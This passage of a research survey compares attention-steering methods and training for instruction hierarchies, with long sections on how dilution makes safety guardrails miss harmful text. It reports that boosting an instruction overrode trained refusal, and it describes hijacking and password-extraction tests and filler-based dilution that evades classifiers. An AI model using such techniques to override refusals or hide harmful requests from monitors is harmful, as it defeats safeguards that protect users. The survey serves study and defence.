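With a target of 30%, SpotLight got the format almost perfect but lost more than half of the correct answers. The score on IFEval, which measures only whether the model follows instructions, also fell. So past some point, more attention to the instructions makes a model worse at following them. A target of 10% avoided most of the damage. Kang and Kim call 30% the official setting, but Venkateswaran and Contractor state that they used 10% for every model and task.

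The second row weakens the case for steering in general. Adding worked examples to the prompt did about as well on format and mathematics as the best steering method, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Examples helped much less on IFEval, where the instructions change from prompt to prompt.

DIRECTER, Kang and Kim's own method, avoids the trade-off by checking the steered prediction at every step. It multiplies the instruction's keys by 100, then accepts the steered model's top token only if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own top token. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If nothing passes, it uses the unsteered prediction. For example, if the unsteered model gives "42" a probability of 0.6, steering can produce an opening quotation mark with an unsteered probability of 0.35, but not one with 0.1, because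 the threshold is 0.3.

Adding the same check to PASTA and SpotLight also reduced the damage they did. The check protects performance on mathematics well, but it limits how far the method could replace training, because it blocks the boost at the steps where the trained model gives compliance a low probability.

### Trained refusal

In the last row of Guardieiro and colleagues' results, a safety classifier scored the model's output and counted output it judged harmful as a success, so a higher score is worse. Adding weight to an instruction let it override the model's trained refusal, and the score rose from 0.000 with the plain instruction to 0.594 with InstABoost.

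The same attention boost strengthened an operator's safety rule in one set of experiments and weakened safety in another. The method amplifies the selected text regardless of what it asks for, so the safety of the result depends on who selects the text.

Unlike an instruction, trained refusal is partly meant to hold when text in the context asks for something harmful. A system that relied entirely on weighted instructions for safety would need another weighted instruction to provide that resistance, and anyone who could change the instruction weights could remove it. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot can't change these weights, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can. They could also fine-tune the refusals away, so trained refusal gives no guarantee against them either.

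### How well the gains hold up

Two papers report unsteered results for Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval that are hard to reconcile. Venkateswaran and Contractor report 42%, which SpotLight raised to 51%. Kang and Kim report 73.5%, which SpotLight, with the same target of 10%, raised to only 76.3%. Both teams had first used another language model to rewrite the prompts so that the instructions stood apart from the task, and this rewriting might account for some of the difference. The steered model in the first paper still did much worse than the unsteered model in the second, so the larger gain may partly come from SpotLight making up for a set-up that weakened the baseline.

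Kang and Kim's results on other models were similar. SpotLight at 10% lowered the IFEval score of Qwen2.5 3B, the model on which Venkateswaran and Contractor had found their largest gain, from 63.9 to 62.8. It raised Qwen2.5 7B from 72.4 to 74.9 and left the 14-billion-parameter version almost unchanged, at 81.7 against 81.6. DIRECTER improved all of them by 2 to 3 points. Kang and Kim were promoting a rival method, but they tuned SpotLight's target on IFEval itself, which should have raised SpotLight's scores.

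Instructions should need the most help in long inputs. Venkateswaran and Contractor note that the responses in their tests were fairly short, and they leave very large contexts to future work. Kang and Kim did test instructions in long inputs, using LIFBench. SpotLight, which was designed to keep the instruction's share of attention from falling, showed no net improvement. At 10%, it scored about 2 points below the unsteered model on structured lists and on multiple documents, and about 2 points above it on single documents. DIRECTER improved substantially only on multiple documents, where it gained 10.8 points, compared with little more than 1 on the other two tasks.

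Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, tested PASTA on newer models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one and asks a question about them. Qwen3-4B scored 45% for answering from the new fact without steering, and 97% when PASTA increased attention to that fact. With Qwen3-14B, PASTA raised the score from 38% to 77%.

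The results were different when the boosted text was an instruction, in this case to replace "he" and "she" with "they". Qwen3-14B already scored 98.4 without steering, and PASTA lowered its score to 91.0. Gemma 3 12B fell from 93.9 to 68.5. Only the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, had much room to improve, and its score rose from 41.3 to 67.4. As training makes models better at following simple instructions, a boost can help less but can still do as much harm.

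The same researchers proposed SEKA, which changes the keys of the chosen text before the model computes attention scores. To find the directions in the keys associated with relevance, they compared the keys of the same passages when followed by a relevant question and by an irrelevant one. SEKA strengthens those directions in selected heads. It scored about 99% on the old-and-new-fact task for every model. On the pronoun task, it raised Gemma 3 4B's score to 81.5 and, unlike PASTA, kept the stronger models' scores roughly the same or improved them slightly.

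Another experiment hid an answer in one of 30 passages. Models usually find such answers most reliably near the start or end, but boosting only the middle passages with SEKA reversed this pattern, so that accuracy was highest for answers in the middle. Boosting all the passages didn't help, and could slightly reduce accuracy there. Because emphasizing one span reduces the emphasis on others, boosting an entire 4,000-token system prompt does little to help the one sentence in it that the model keeps failing to follow.

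All these follow-up tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current ones. They also provide little evidence about reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If the theory of competing rules is right, a constant bias should do less to keep the model following an instruction as the output gets longer.

### What it takes to run these methods

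PASTA can't use fast attention implementations such as FlashAttention, because it has to edit the attention weights after the model has computed them. These implementations never store all the weights. They work through the text in blocks and keep only the output. For a context of 32,000 tokens, a single attention head has about half a billion weights, one for each pair of a token and an earlier token.

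Li, Niu and colleagues measured the time and memory that PASTA and SEKA add to an 8-billion-parameter model with prompts of about 4,400 tokens. PASTA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, and the peak memory for ten prompts at once from 28 to 51 gigabytes. SEKA, whose edit to the keys is compatible with FlashAttention, added 0.03 seconds per prompt and almost no memory.

SpotLight has to compute the softmax twice. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering raised the average time per IFEval answer from 3.70 to 4.91 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested without batching or other optimisations, so the gap would probably be wider in a commercial service. Kang and Kim found that DIRECTER was more than twice as fast as SpotLight and about 16% slower than no steering. InstABoost's constant bias doesn't depend on the current weights, so it could in principle be added before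 the softmax, but the published code also edits the attention pattern.

PASTA's search for heads also takes hundreds to thousands of test examples for each model. Every method requires marking the instruction, which a language model did in the IFEval experiments by rewriting the prompts. Ordinary messages mix instructions with content, so a program could mark the wrong sentence and increase attention to it.

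Customers of a closed model can't use any of these methods. The customers send text to a company's servers and get text back, with no access to the keys or the attention weights. They can't use classifier-free guidance either, because it needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token. They can change only the text of the prompt unless the company builds steering into its service and lets them mark the text to emphasise.

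## Experiments with competing instructions

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of conflicting instructions. For example, a system prompt might tell a model to answer only in English, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan, written only in French. No answer can satisfy both, and a program can check which instruction the model followed. The other five pairs set incompatible rules for capital letters, word count, sentence count, and the use and frequency of certain words.

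The experiments combine every pair of competing instructions with 100 writing tasks and run each combination twice, once with each instruction in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 prompts. In the language conflicts, the system prompt therefore asks for English half the time and French the other half. If it always asked for English, a model that always writes English would seem to respect the system prompt. An answer that mixes the two languages counts as following neither instruction.

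The models complied with a single constraint between 75% and 91% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, they followed the system prompt's constraint between 10% and 46% of the time on average, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 7% of the time in the simplest version. A model that ignored rank would follow the system prompt about as often as the user, so a rate this low means that the model favoured the user's message, which came later and contained the task.

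Models that mentioned the conflict didn't always follow the system prompt. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned it in 20% of its answers, and in those answers it followed the user more often (38%) than the system prompt (31%). When GPT-4o mentioned a conflict, it almost never followed the user, but about half of those answers satisfied neither constraint.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of conflict, with 3,538 examples in four categories. In rule following, the system prompt may forbid commas while the user asks for at least three. In task execution, the system prompt asks for the verbs in the user's text, and the text starts with a request to translate it into Spanish. In tool use, the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool's output. The safety category is a game in which the model guards a password while the user tries to extract it or make the model print "Access Granted",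 so a high safety score doesn't show that a model refuses dangerous requests.

Each model also received the instructions in a single user message with no conflict, to measure how well it could do the tasks at all. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 92% in this setting. With conflicting instructions, GPT-4o scored 70% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 14%. GPT-4o's lead probably reflects the hierarchy training that OpenAI described in 2024.

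### Emphatic wording and stated rules

If a model keeps following a competing instruction, a developer can word the intended one more forcefully. Geng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt. Compliance rose from 14% to 32% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 47% to 64% for GPT-4o, but only from 7% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Emphasis also strengthens user instructions that conflict with the system prompt. In IHEval's text-generation task, the models averaged 28% when the system prompt and the user both used mild wording. Strict wording in the system prompt alone raised the score to 51%, and strict wording from the user alone lowered it to 10%. When both were strict, the score was 25%, slightly lower than when both were mild. A developer therefore gains no lasting advantage from forceful wording, because anyone can use it.

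Telling models which instructions take priority did little better. Zhang, Li and colleagues opened the system prompt with a paragraph that ranked system messages above user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 14% to 17%, but GPT-4o's scores fell from 72% to 66% on task execution and from 63% to 56% on tool use.

A more specific prompt worked much better. Geng and colleagues labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model which to follow if they conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B then complied 76% of the time with this guidance in the system prompt and 80% with it in the user's message, compared with 33% and 37% for the same guidance without labels. So the model could apply a priority fairly well once the two instructions were pointed out to it. Geng and colleagues add that such labelling is often impractical in real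 applications.

### The chief executive and the intern

In the March 2026 version of their study, Geng and colleagues also report that social authority influences models more than the division between system and user. The prompts testing social authority put both constraints in the user's message but attribute them to different sources. The two sources are a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts.

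In a later run of these tests, Llama 3.1 8B followed the more authoritative side between 42% and 48% of the time with short prompts, compared with 7% for the system prompt. A model that ignored the framing could also score up to 50%, so much of the gap may come from how rarely the model follows the system prompt rather than from deference to chief executives. With longer, more detailed prompts, some models reached about 60%, which is better evidence of deference, though the order of the constraints could have contributed.

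Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found a similar gap inside Llama 3.1 8B by calculating how much each constraint contributed to the first token of the answer. The system prompt's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of conflicts. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, the majority's constraint contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. By about the tenth layer, a simple classifier could predict fairly well from the activations which constraint the model would follow.

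### How V-Steer works

In July 2026, Zeng, Lee and colleagues turned this measurement into a steering method, V-Steer, in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. The method requires the spans of the privileged instruction *A* and the conflicting instruction *B* to be specified in advance.

The model first reads the whole prompt and stores the keys and values of its tokens in a cache, as it normally would. V-Steer then takes the token *y* that the model is most likely to write first. If the system prompt asks for English and the user for French, this might be "Je". For every attention head *h* and every token *t* of the prompt, V-Steer calculates how much that token directly adds to the score of *y*:

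$$c_{h,t}=\alpha_{h,t}\,\left(W_h^{\top}r_y\right)\cdot v_{h,t}$$

Here α is the attention weight and *v* the value. The matrix *W* maps the head's output back into the activation vector, and *r* is the vector the model uses to score the token *y*. The product is large when the head attends strongly to a token whose value raises the score of "Je".

V-Steer adds up these contributions over each span to get one total for *A* and one for *B*. It selects the heads in which *B*'s total exceeds *A*'s by more than a small threshold. In those heads, it multiplies *A*'s stored values by 3.5 (a boost of 2.5 on top of the original) and *B*'s by 0.25 (a suppression of 0.75). The model then writes its answer using the edited cache.

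Suppose a selected head gives a weight of 0.3 to the system's instruction, 0.4 to the user's and 0.3 to the question. If the two instructions push equally hard per unit of weight, the system's towards English (+1) and the user's towards French (−1), their combined push is −0.1, slightly towards French. The edit raises the system's push to 1.05 and reduces the user's to 0.1, so the combined push becomes 0.95, strongly towards English, while the question keeps its weight of 0.3. If we applied the same factors to the attention weights instead, the weights would add up to 1.45, and rescaling them to sum to 1 would cut the question's share to 0.21.

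V-Steer thus avoids the side effect of the softmax, in which emphasizing one span takes weight from all the others. But because nothing brings the total back to 1, a head's output can become unusually large. This may be why the choice of heads matters. When Zeng, Lee and colleagues steered every head of Llama 3.1 8B, compliance barely changed, but the share of answers that degenerated into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%. Steering only the heads that V-Steer had not selected gave 5% compliance in the simplest version of the test, no better than without steering.

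The edit also adds little time, because it happens once, before the answer begins, and is compatible with FlashAttention. Llama 3.1 8B took 10.4 milliseconds per token with V-Steer and 10.3 without it. Attention steering, which couldn't use FlashAttention, took 24.7 milliseconds, 2.4 times as long as without steering.

### Results against prompts

Zeng, Lee and colleagues tested V-Steer on three of the models from *Control Illusion*, using short and long prompts and two layouts. V-Steer raised compliance with the system prompt from under 18% in every setting to between 70% and 92%. With emphatic wording, compliance reached 32% at most. An analysis of the attention heads suggests this was because adding the emphatic sentence hardly changed which heads favoured the user's instruction. With attention steering using PASTA's rule, compliance reached between 58% and 79%.

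The emphatic sentence is a weak rival, however. V-Steer receives the location of both instructions, and the labelled prompt of Geng and colleagues gives the model much the same information in words. These are the results for short prompts with the simplest layout:

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Conflict | Emphatic wording | Labels and stated priority | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
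| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 7% | 11% | 52% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 10% | 12% | 54% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 14% | 32% | 80% | 83% |

V-Steer scores much higher than the labelled prompt on the two small models, but the difference is 3.5 points on the 70-billion-parameter model. If larger models can generally act on labels this well, the labels may account for most of V-Steer's benefit on those models, although a single large model is weak evidence that they can.

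V-Steer can also favor the less authoritative side. When the researchers boosted the intern's constraint and suppressed the chief executive's, Llama 3.1 8B followed the chief executive 15% of the time instead of 42%. They did this to counteract a bias, but as with attention steering, the result depends on who marks the text to boost or suppress.

### Results against trained models

On IHEval, Zeng, Lee and colleagues compared V-Steer with models that other researchers had trained to respect the hierarchy. RealGuardrails is a training set built from 1,850 real system prompts. One version trains a model on example answers, and another adds pairs of better and worse answers. Verifier supervision trains on artificial conflicts, each with a small program that checks the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores under conflict were:

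| Method | Rules | Tasks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| Hierarchy stated in the prompt | 17.0 | 10.9 | 26.8 |
| V-Steer | 70.8 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| V-Steer and stated hierarchy | 67.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| V-Steer on whole messages | 71.3 | 10.0 | 61.5 |
| V-Steer on whole messages and stated hierarchy | 67.6 | 31.8 | 75.4 |
| RealGuardrails, examples only | 25.2 | 31.4 | 77.1 |
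| RealGuardrails, examples and pairs | 64.9 | 51.2 | 85.5 |
| Verifier supervision | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |

V-Steer beat every trained model on rules such as "no commas" but did much worse than the best of them on safety (39.1 against 85.5). It raised resistance to attempts to make the model print "Access Granted" from 19 to 59, but resistance to attempts to extract the password rose only from 11 to 19. Zeng, Lee and colleagues suggest that guarding a password is harder to steer because it requires withholding information rather than meeting a specific constraint.

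Stating the hierarchy barely helped by itself, but combined with V-Steer it added 15 points to the safety score and 17 to the task score. Marking the whole system prompt as *A* and everything else as *B* raised safety further, to 75.4 with the stated hierarchy. But it cut the task score to between 10 and 32, because in those tasks the user's message also contains the text the model has to process.

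Some of the safety figures may make steering look more effective than it is. When the researchers increased the boost, fewer hijacking attempts succeeded, partly because the model had stopped writing coherently and so didn't produce the phrase "Access Granted".

Training had uneven effects too. Adding the pairs of answers to RealGuardrails lowered the safety score on Qwen2.5 7B from 61.2 to 20.7, although it had raised the score on Llama. V-Steer's best safety score on Qwen was 46.3. No method in the table has a convincing result for tool use on Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored close to zero whenever a tool's output appeared in its proper format, even without a conflict, so the problem seems to be more basic than how the model prioritizes instructions.

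A comparison across model sizes uses HieraCRO, which trains a model on a large collection of system and user instructions. The table gives average IHEval scores. For whole messages, it shows the better of two scores, one with the stated hierarchy and one without.

| Model | No steering | HieraCRO (trained) | V-Steer | V-Steer and stated hierarchy | Whole messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42.8 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 47.7 |
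| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.1 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 45.7 |

With exact marks and the stated hierarchy, V-Steer scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than training on three of the four models. Matching training is a strong result for a method that changes no weights. With whole messages marked, V-Steer scored 11 to 18 points lower than training on the Qwen models and about 1 point lower on Llama.

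### What steering costs when nothing is wrong

Marking whole messages also reduces the influence of the user's question. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 8.5 points, from 66.1 to 57.6. Two other general tests lost about 2 points each. Reducing the suppression strength from 0.75 to 0.25 limited the MMLU loss to 1.9 points, but compliance when instructions conflicted fell from 83% to 61%.

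Steering with exact marks also did some harm when the system prompt and the user agreed. Llama 3.1 8B's average IHEval score fell by only 2 points, but its scores on the two password tests fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. If this is typical, the software should steer only when instructions conflict, so it has to detect conflicts as well as locate the instructions.

### Who marks the spans?

The main objection to V-Steer is that someone must first mark which parts of the prompt to boost and which to suppress. In the experiments, this information came from the benchmarks. For *Control Illusion*, a program searched the prompt for the known wording of each constraint. For IHEval, it read the conflicting text from a field in the dataset and applied different rules to different categories. In rule following, for instance, it suppressed the contrary rule at the end of the user's message and boosted the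 rest of that message. In task execution, it boosted the whole message, including the contrary request. A deployed system has no such field, and the trained models in the comparison didn't use one.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues tried three ways of finding the spans without these answers. In one, they asked a language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Llama 3.1 8B, to copy out the two constraints. When they gave the extracting model one worked example, compliance on *Control Illusion* was almost as high as with exact marks. But they had also told it that the prompt contained two conflicting constraints, one in the system message and one in the user's. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether a prompt contains a conflict, and most prompts don't.

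Marking whole messages requires only their roles, which the software already has. On *Control Illusion*, this method scored between 69% and 89% in eleven of twelve settings and 49% in the other. It works there because the user's message contains little besides a short task and the conflicting constraint. On IHEval, where messages are more mixed, it scored well below exact marking on the three Qwen models.

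The remaining method, V-Auto, sorts the attention heads of one layer into two groups by where they attend and marks the stretch of text each group attends to most. It scored between 29% and 58% on *Control Illusion*, so attention patterns alone aren't a reliable way to identify which instructions conflict.

These tests answer the objection only for simple prompts, where an instruction's rank depends on which message contains it. Suppose the system prompt is "answer in English unless the user prefers another language" and the user asks for French. The request is permitted, but software that boosts the system prompt and suppresses the user's message could override it. Telling this case apart from a real conflict requires understanding both the system prompt and the request.

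*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts failures in reasoning models into three kinds. A model may fail to identify the instructions or the conflict between them, identify the conflict but prioritize the wrong side, or choose the right side but still write an answer that doesn't comply. V-Steer directly addresses the third kind, since the marks already identify the instructions and which of them take priority. If another language model supplies the marks, the judgement about priority comes from that model's training, and an attacker can try to mislead that model instead.

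Marking privileged spans becomes harder with more sources of instructions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ManyIH-Bench, which has 853 agent tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege. V-Steer compares one privileged span with one rival, but 12 levels make 66 possible pairs.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Training can teach a model to find and resolve conflicts by itself. OpenAI's IH-Challenge, the dataset behind the GPT-5-Mini results described earlier, does this with simple tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that failures would reflect wrong priorities rather than difficulty. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, a short program that grades the answer, and a gap for a lower-ranking message, which the attacker model writes during training. Reinforcement learning rewards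 GPT-5-Mini for answers that pass the grader.

The tasks that penalise refusing a harmless request are meant to stop the model from learning a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model followed the rules more often, partly because it refused more. Robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

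The training carried over to conflicts that no simple program can grade. On OpenAI's own multi-turn conversations, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 0.86 in those between system and developer. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On a fixed set of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. These gains show that the failures of 2024 were not a fixed limit of the technology. The V-Steer experiments used much weaker models and different tests, so these results can't show how V-Steer would do on GPT-5-Mini.

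In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues trained models to reason about how instructions relate to each other before answering. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, so a model couldn't earn its reward by always ignoring the user or always complying. The version published in July 2026 reports that attacks outside the training data succeeded up to 20 percentage points less often.

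A model that ranks one pair of instruction sources correctly may still fail with another. McCauley and colleagues tested 37 model variants on 2,336 scenarios for *IH-Benchmark* (2026). According to the summary of their results in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), strong compliance with the system over the user did not predict resistance to instructions in a tool's output. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) introduces a test with 78,894 examples in six languages. Models respected the hierarchy more often on this test when the two competing instructions were in different languages.

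Guo and colleagues also tested whether making an instruction more prominent still helps after such training. They tried repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking message (the *sandwich defence*) and several other safeguards, including restating the hierarchy in the system prompt. Before training, the sandwich made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After training, the safeguards added at most a little robustness, with a larger loss of capability, and some made both worse. A separate check on the finished answer still helped against people who kept revising their attacks, cutting the share of tasks they broke from 11.7% to 7.1%. This check uses another copy of the trained model to look for broken rules in the answer, and adds no weight to the instruction itself.

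## Experiments on deliberate dilution

An attacker can also weaken an instruction without contradicting it, by surrounding it with a large amount of harmless text. The same text can weaken a trained safety response. Training builds the tendency to refuse into the weights, but something in the context, usually harmful content, still has to trigger the refusal. If that content has too little influence on the output, even a well-trained model may not refuse.

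Filler can make a rule such as "refuse requests for weapons" fail by diluting either the rule or the request it should apply to. Steering can boost the rule because its position is known, but it can't target the harmful request, which nobody has marked. The best measurements of dilution so far concern this unmarked text, and they were made on classifiers rather than assistants.

### Separating dilution from length

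*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 *guardrails*, the classifiers that companies place around a language model to check its inputs and outputs. Each guardrail is itself a language model, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The study ran two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, for a total of 15 configurations.

As an input gets longer, the harmful part usually makes up a smaller share of it. Chen and colleagues used a paired design to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. In one version, they placed a short harmful text among neutral Wikipedia passages, so its share shrank as the input grew. In the other, they repeated the harmful text to fill the same length, so nothing diluted it. Inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words.

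| Input length | Harmful text among neutral text | Harmful text repeated |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 words | 76.0% detected | 85.4% detected |
| About 32,000 words | 25.1% detected | 67.5% detected |
| Change in points | −50.9 | −17.9 |

These averages count each of the 13 models once, using strict mode for models with two modes. By these averages, length accounts for about 18 points of the loss and dilution for the other 33, but the split is only approximate. Repeating the same harmful sentence hundreds of times gives a guardrail hundreds of chances to detect it, so the repeated version may understate how much loss length causes in ordinary text.

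Long inputs mainly made the guardrails miss harmful text rather than guess at random, since accuracy on harmless texts rose by an average of 1.3 points across the 15 configurations. A few models also stopped giving valid verdicts. WildGuard's detection fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, and about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length were unusable, which the scoring counted as errors. A loss that large is not inevitable, as detection by OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the largest model in the study, fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%.

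Liu's retrieval experiments suggested that neutral filler is almost harmless unless it competes with the target. Here neutral filler did great damage, and filler on the same topic as the harmful text did slightly less damage than unrelated filler. This may be because Liu's contexts ended by naming what the model had to find, while a guardrail has to decide whether anything in the input is unsafe. Following a standing rule such as "ask before deleting anything" is probably more like the guardrail's task.

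Guardrails caught harmful text more often at either end of an input than in the middle, and for user prompts this gap widened from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at about 16,000. Six guardrails also lost between 33 and 41 points on average when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention the last input token gives to the harmful text in those six guardrails. The model produces its verdict from this token. Averaged over all heads and layers, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. If attention had been spread evenly across all tokens, it would have fallen by a factor of dozens. The heads were therefore fairly selective, but not enough to keep the verdicts reliable.

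Diluting harmful text also lowered the average *logit margin* in all six guardrails. This margin is the model's output score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and the guardrail flags the text when the margin is positive. In several guardrails, much of the distribution moved below zero. When the harmful text filled the whole input, attention to it rose with length, and the margins showed no systematic fall.

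To test whether attention to the harmful text, the margin, and detection move together, Chen and colleagues treated each guardrail at each of eight input lengths as one data point, for 48 in total. The correlation was 0.76 between attention and the margin, and 0.88 between the margin and detection. Input length alone could produce these correlations, since all three quantities fall as the input grows. A partial correlation removes this shared trend and shows whether a guardrail with more attention on the harmful text than its input length predicts also has a larger margin than that length predicts.

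| Link | Correlation | After accounting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and detection | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and detection | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The shared effect of length therefore can't explain the whole pattern. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that falling attention causes the missed detections, because some other factor could drive attention, margin and detection. Guardrail quality could be that factor, since the correction doesn't remove differences between the six models. A better-trained model could have more attention on harmful text, larger margins and higher detection without the first causing the others. The high correlation between margin and detection is unsurprising, since the sign of the margin determines the verdict.

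Changing the attention provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues did this for inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words, where the six guardrails detected 47.8% of harmful texts. They multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful text and rescaled the weights, much as PASTA does for an instruction, but only in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful text over filler. In a separate test, they hid parts of the input.

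| Change | Effect on detection, in points |
|---|---|
| Attention to harmful text × 2 | +1.5 |
| Attention to harmful text × 4 | +3.8 |
| Attention to harmful text × 8 | +6.4 |
| The same multipliers in random heads | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Surrounding text hidden | +22.5 |
| Harmful text hidden, an equal amount of filler left visible | −23.8 |

Increasing attention in the right heads raised detection, so attention is at least part of the cause. But an eightfold boost recovered little more than a quarter of what hiding the filler recovered. The boost changed only the last token's attention in a few heads. Hiding the filler also stopped it from taking attention in every other head and from mixing into the harmful text's vectors. The gain was still growing at a factor of eight, so a larger multiplier might have recovered more.

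The last row of the table shows that the guardrails still flagged 24.0% of the inputs when the harmful text was hidden and only filler was visible. Some of the original 47.8% may therefore have been flagged for reasons other than their harmful text.

### How training had already raised attention

Chen and colleagues also compared each of the six guardrails with the general model its developers built it from. Largely the same heads favoured harmful text in both, but at the greatest length the guardrail's top heads gave harmful text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the general model's did.

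Training had apparently done something similar to attention steering, by strengthening heads that already existed. Unlike the amplification experiment, the trained guardrail has the advantage of finding the harmful text by itself. This makes it harder to treat salience and training as alternatives, since training is one way to determine which kinds of text become salient.

### Two remedies without retraining

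The location of harmful text is unknown in deployment, so Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require it. *Chunked detection* cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one separately, and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. Removing the surrounding text restores the harmful text's share of what is checked, and the method works even on a closed model.

*Attention-head sharpening* divides the attention scores in the selected heads by a number τ below 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between the scores. If one harmful token scores 2 and a hundred neutral tokens score 1 each, the harmful token gets 2.6% of the attention. With τ = 0.5, the scores become 4 and 2, and the harmful token's share rises to 6.9%. Unlike a bias on a marked span, sharpening shifts attention toward the tokens the head already scores highest, so it helps only if those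 are the right tokens.

The best settings varied with length, so Chen and colleagues used part of their own data to choose them separately for each range of lengths, and for prompts and responses. If the unmodified guardrail flagged an input, they kept that verdict. The table gives averages for six guardrails. F1 combines the share of harmful texts flagged with the share of flags that were correct.

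| Test | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text among Wikipedia passages (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Long attack prompts, first collection (detection) | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Long attack prompts, second collection (detection) | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Lengthened model outputs, first collection (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Lengthened model outputs, second collection (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
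| Average gain | – | 21.8 | 12.6 |

The attack collections contain no harmless texts, so chunking's perfect score on them doesn't account for false alarms. On the Wikipedia test, chunking raised the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. The risk grows with the number of pieces. Even if each piece had a 0.3% chance of triggering a false alarm, 512 independent pieces would trigger at least one 79% of the time. With 64-word pieces and the longest inputs, the measured rate was 75.5%.

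Chunking also nearly tripled the number of tokens processed at the longest input length, while sharpening increased it by about three-quarters. Chunking can miss text that is harmful only in combination with text in another chunk. Gains also varied widely around the average. Chunking added 40 points for one guardrail and none for PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs well.

Chen and colleagues did not compare either remedy with further training. The guardrails had been trained almost entirely on short texts, and training them on long inputs might close much of the gap. We therefore can't judge from these results whether sharpening is a good substitute for such training.

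### How far the analogy goes

A guardrail's only task is to find harmful content without being given its position. When an assistant has to keep answering in French, the software has the position of the French instruction, so that instruction is easier to boost than the harmful text in these experiments. But the assistant also has to write a useful answer, so it can't ignore the surrounding text as a guardrail can.

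In the amplification experiment, Chen and colleagues told the program exactly where the harmful text was, which no deployed safety system would know. The experiment therefore tests whether more attention helps once the text has been found. Assuming a known location is reasonable for a system prompt, but when an attacker has buried a request, finding it is most of the difficulty.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran a test closer to the case of assistants. They gave three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. When the models judged sentences one at a time, they caught between 70% and 98% of the harmful ones, depending on the model and dataset, with many false alarms. In lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, they caught fewer as the list grew, even though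 the prompt explicitly told them to look for harmful sentences. They did best overall when about a quarter of the list was harmful, and generally found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning.

### Assistants in long contexts

Refusals seem to hold up better than the guardrails' verdicts when text is added, at least when the harmful request is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that 15 models responded safely to such requests 100% of the time on average with no added context and 95% at 64,000 tokens, though Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. Trained refusal can therefore withstand a lot of dilution, but not in every model.

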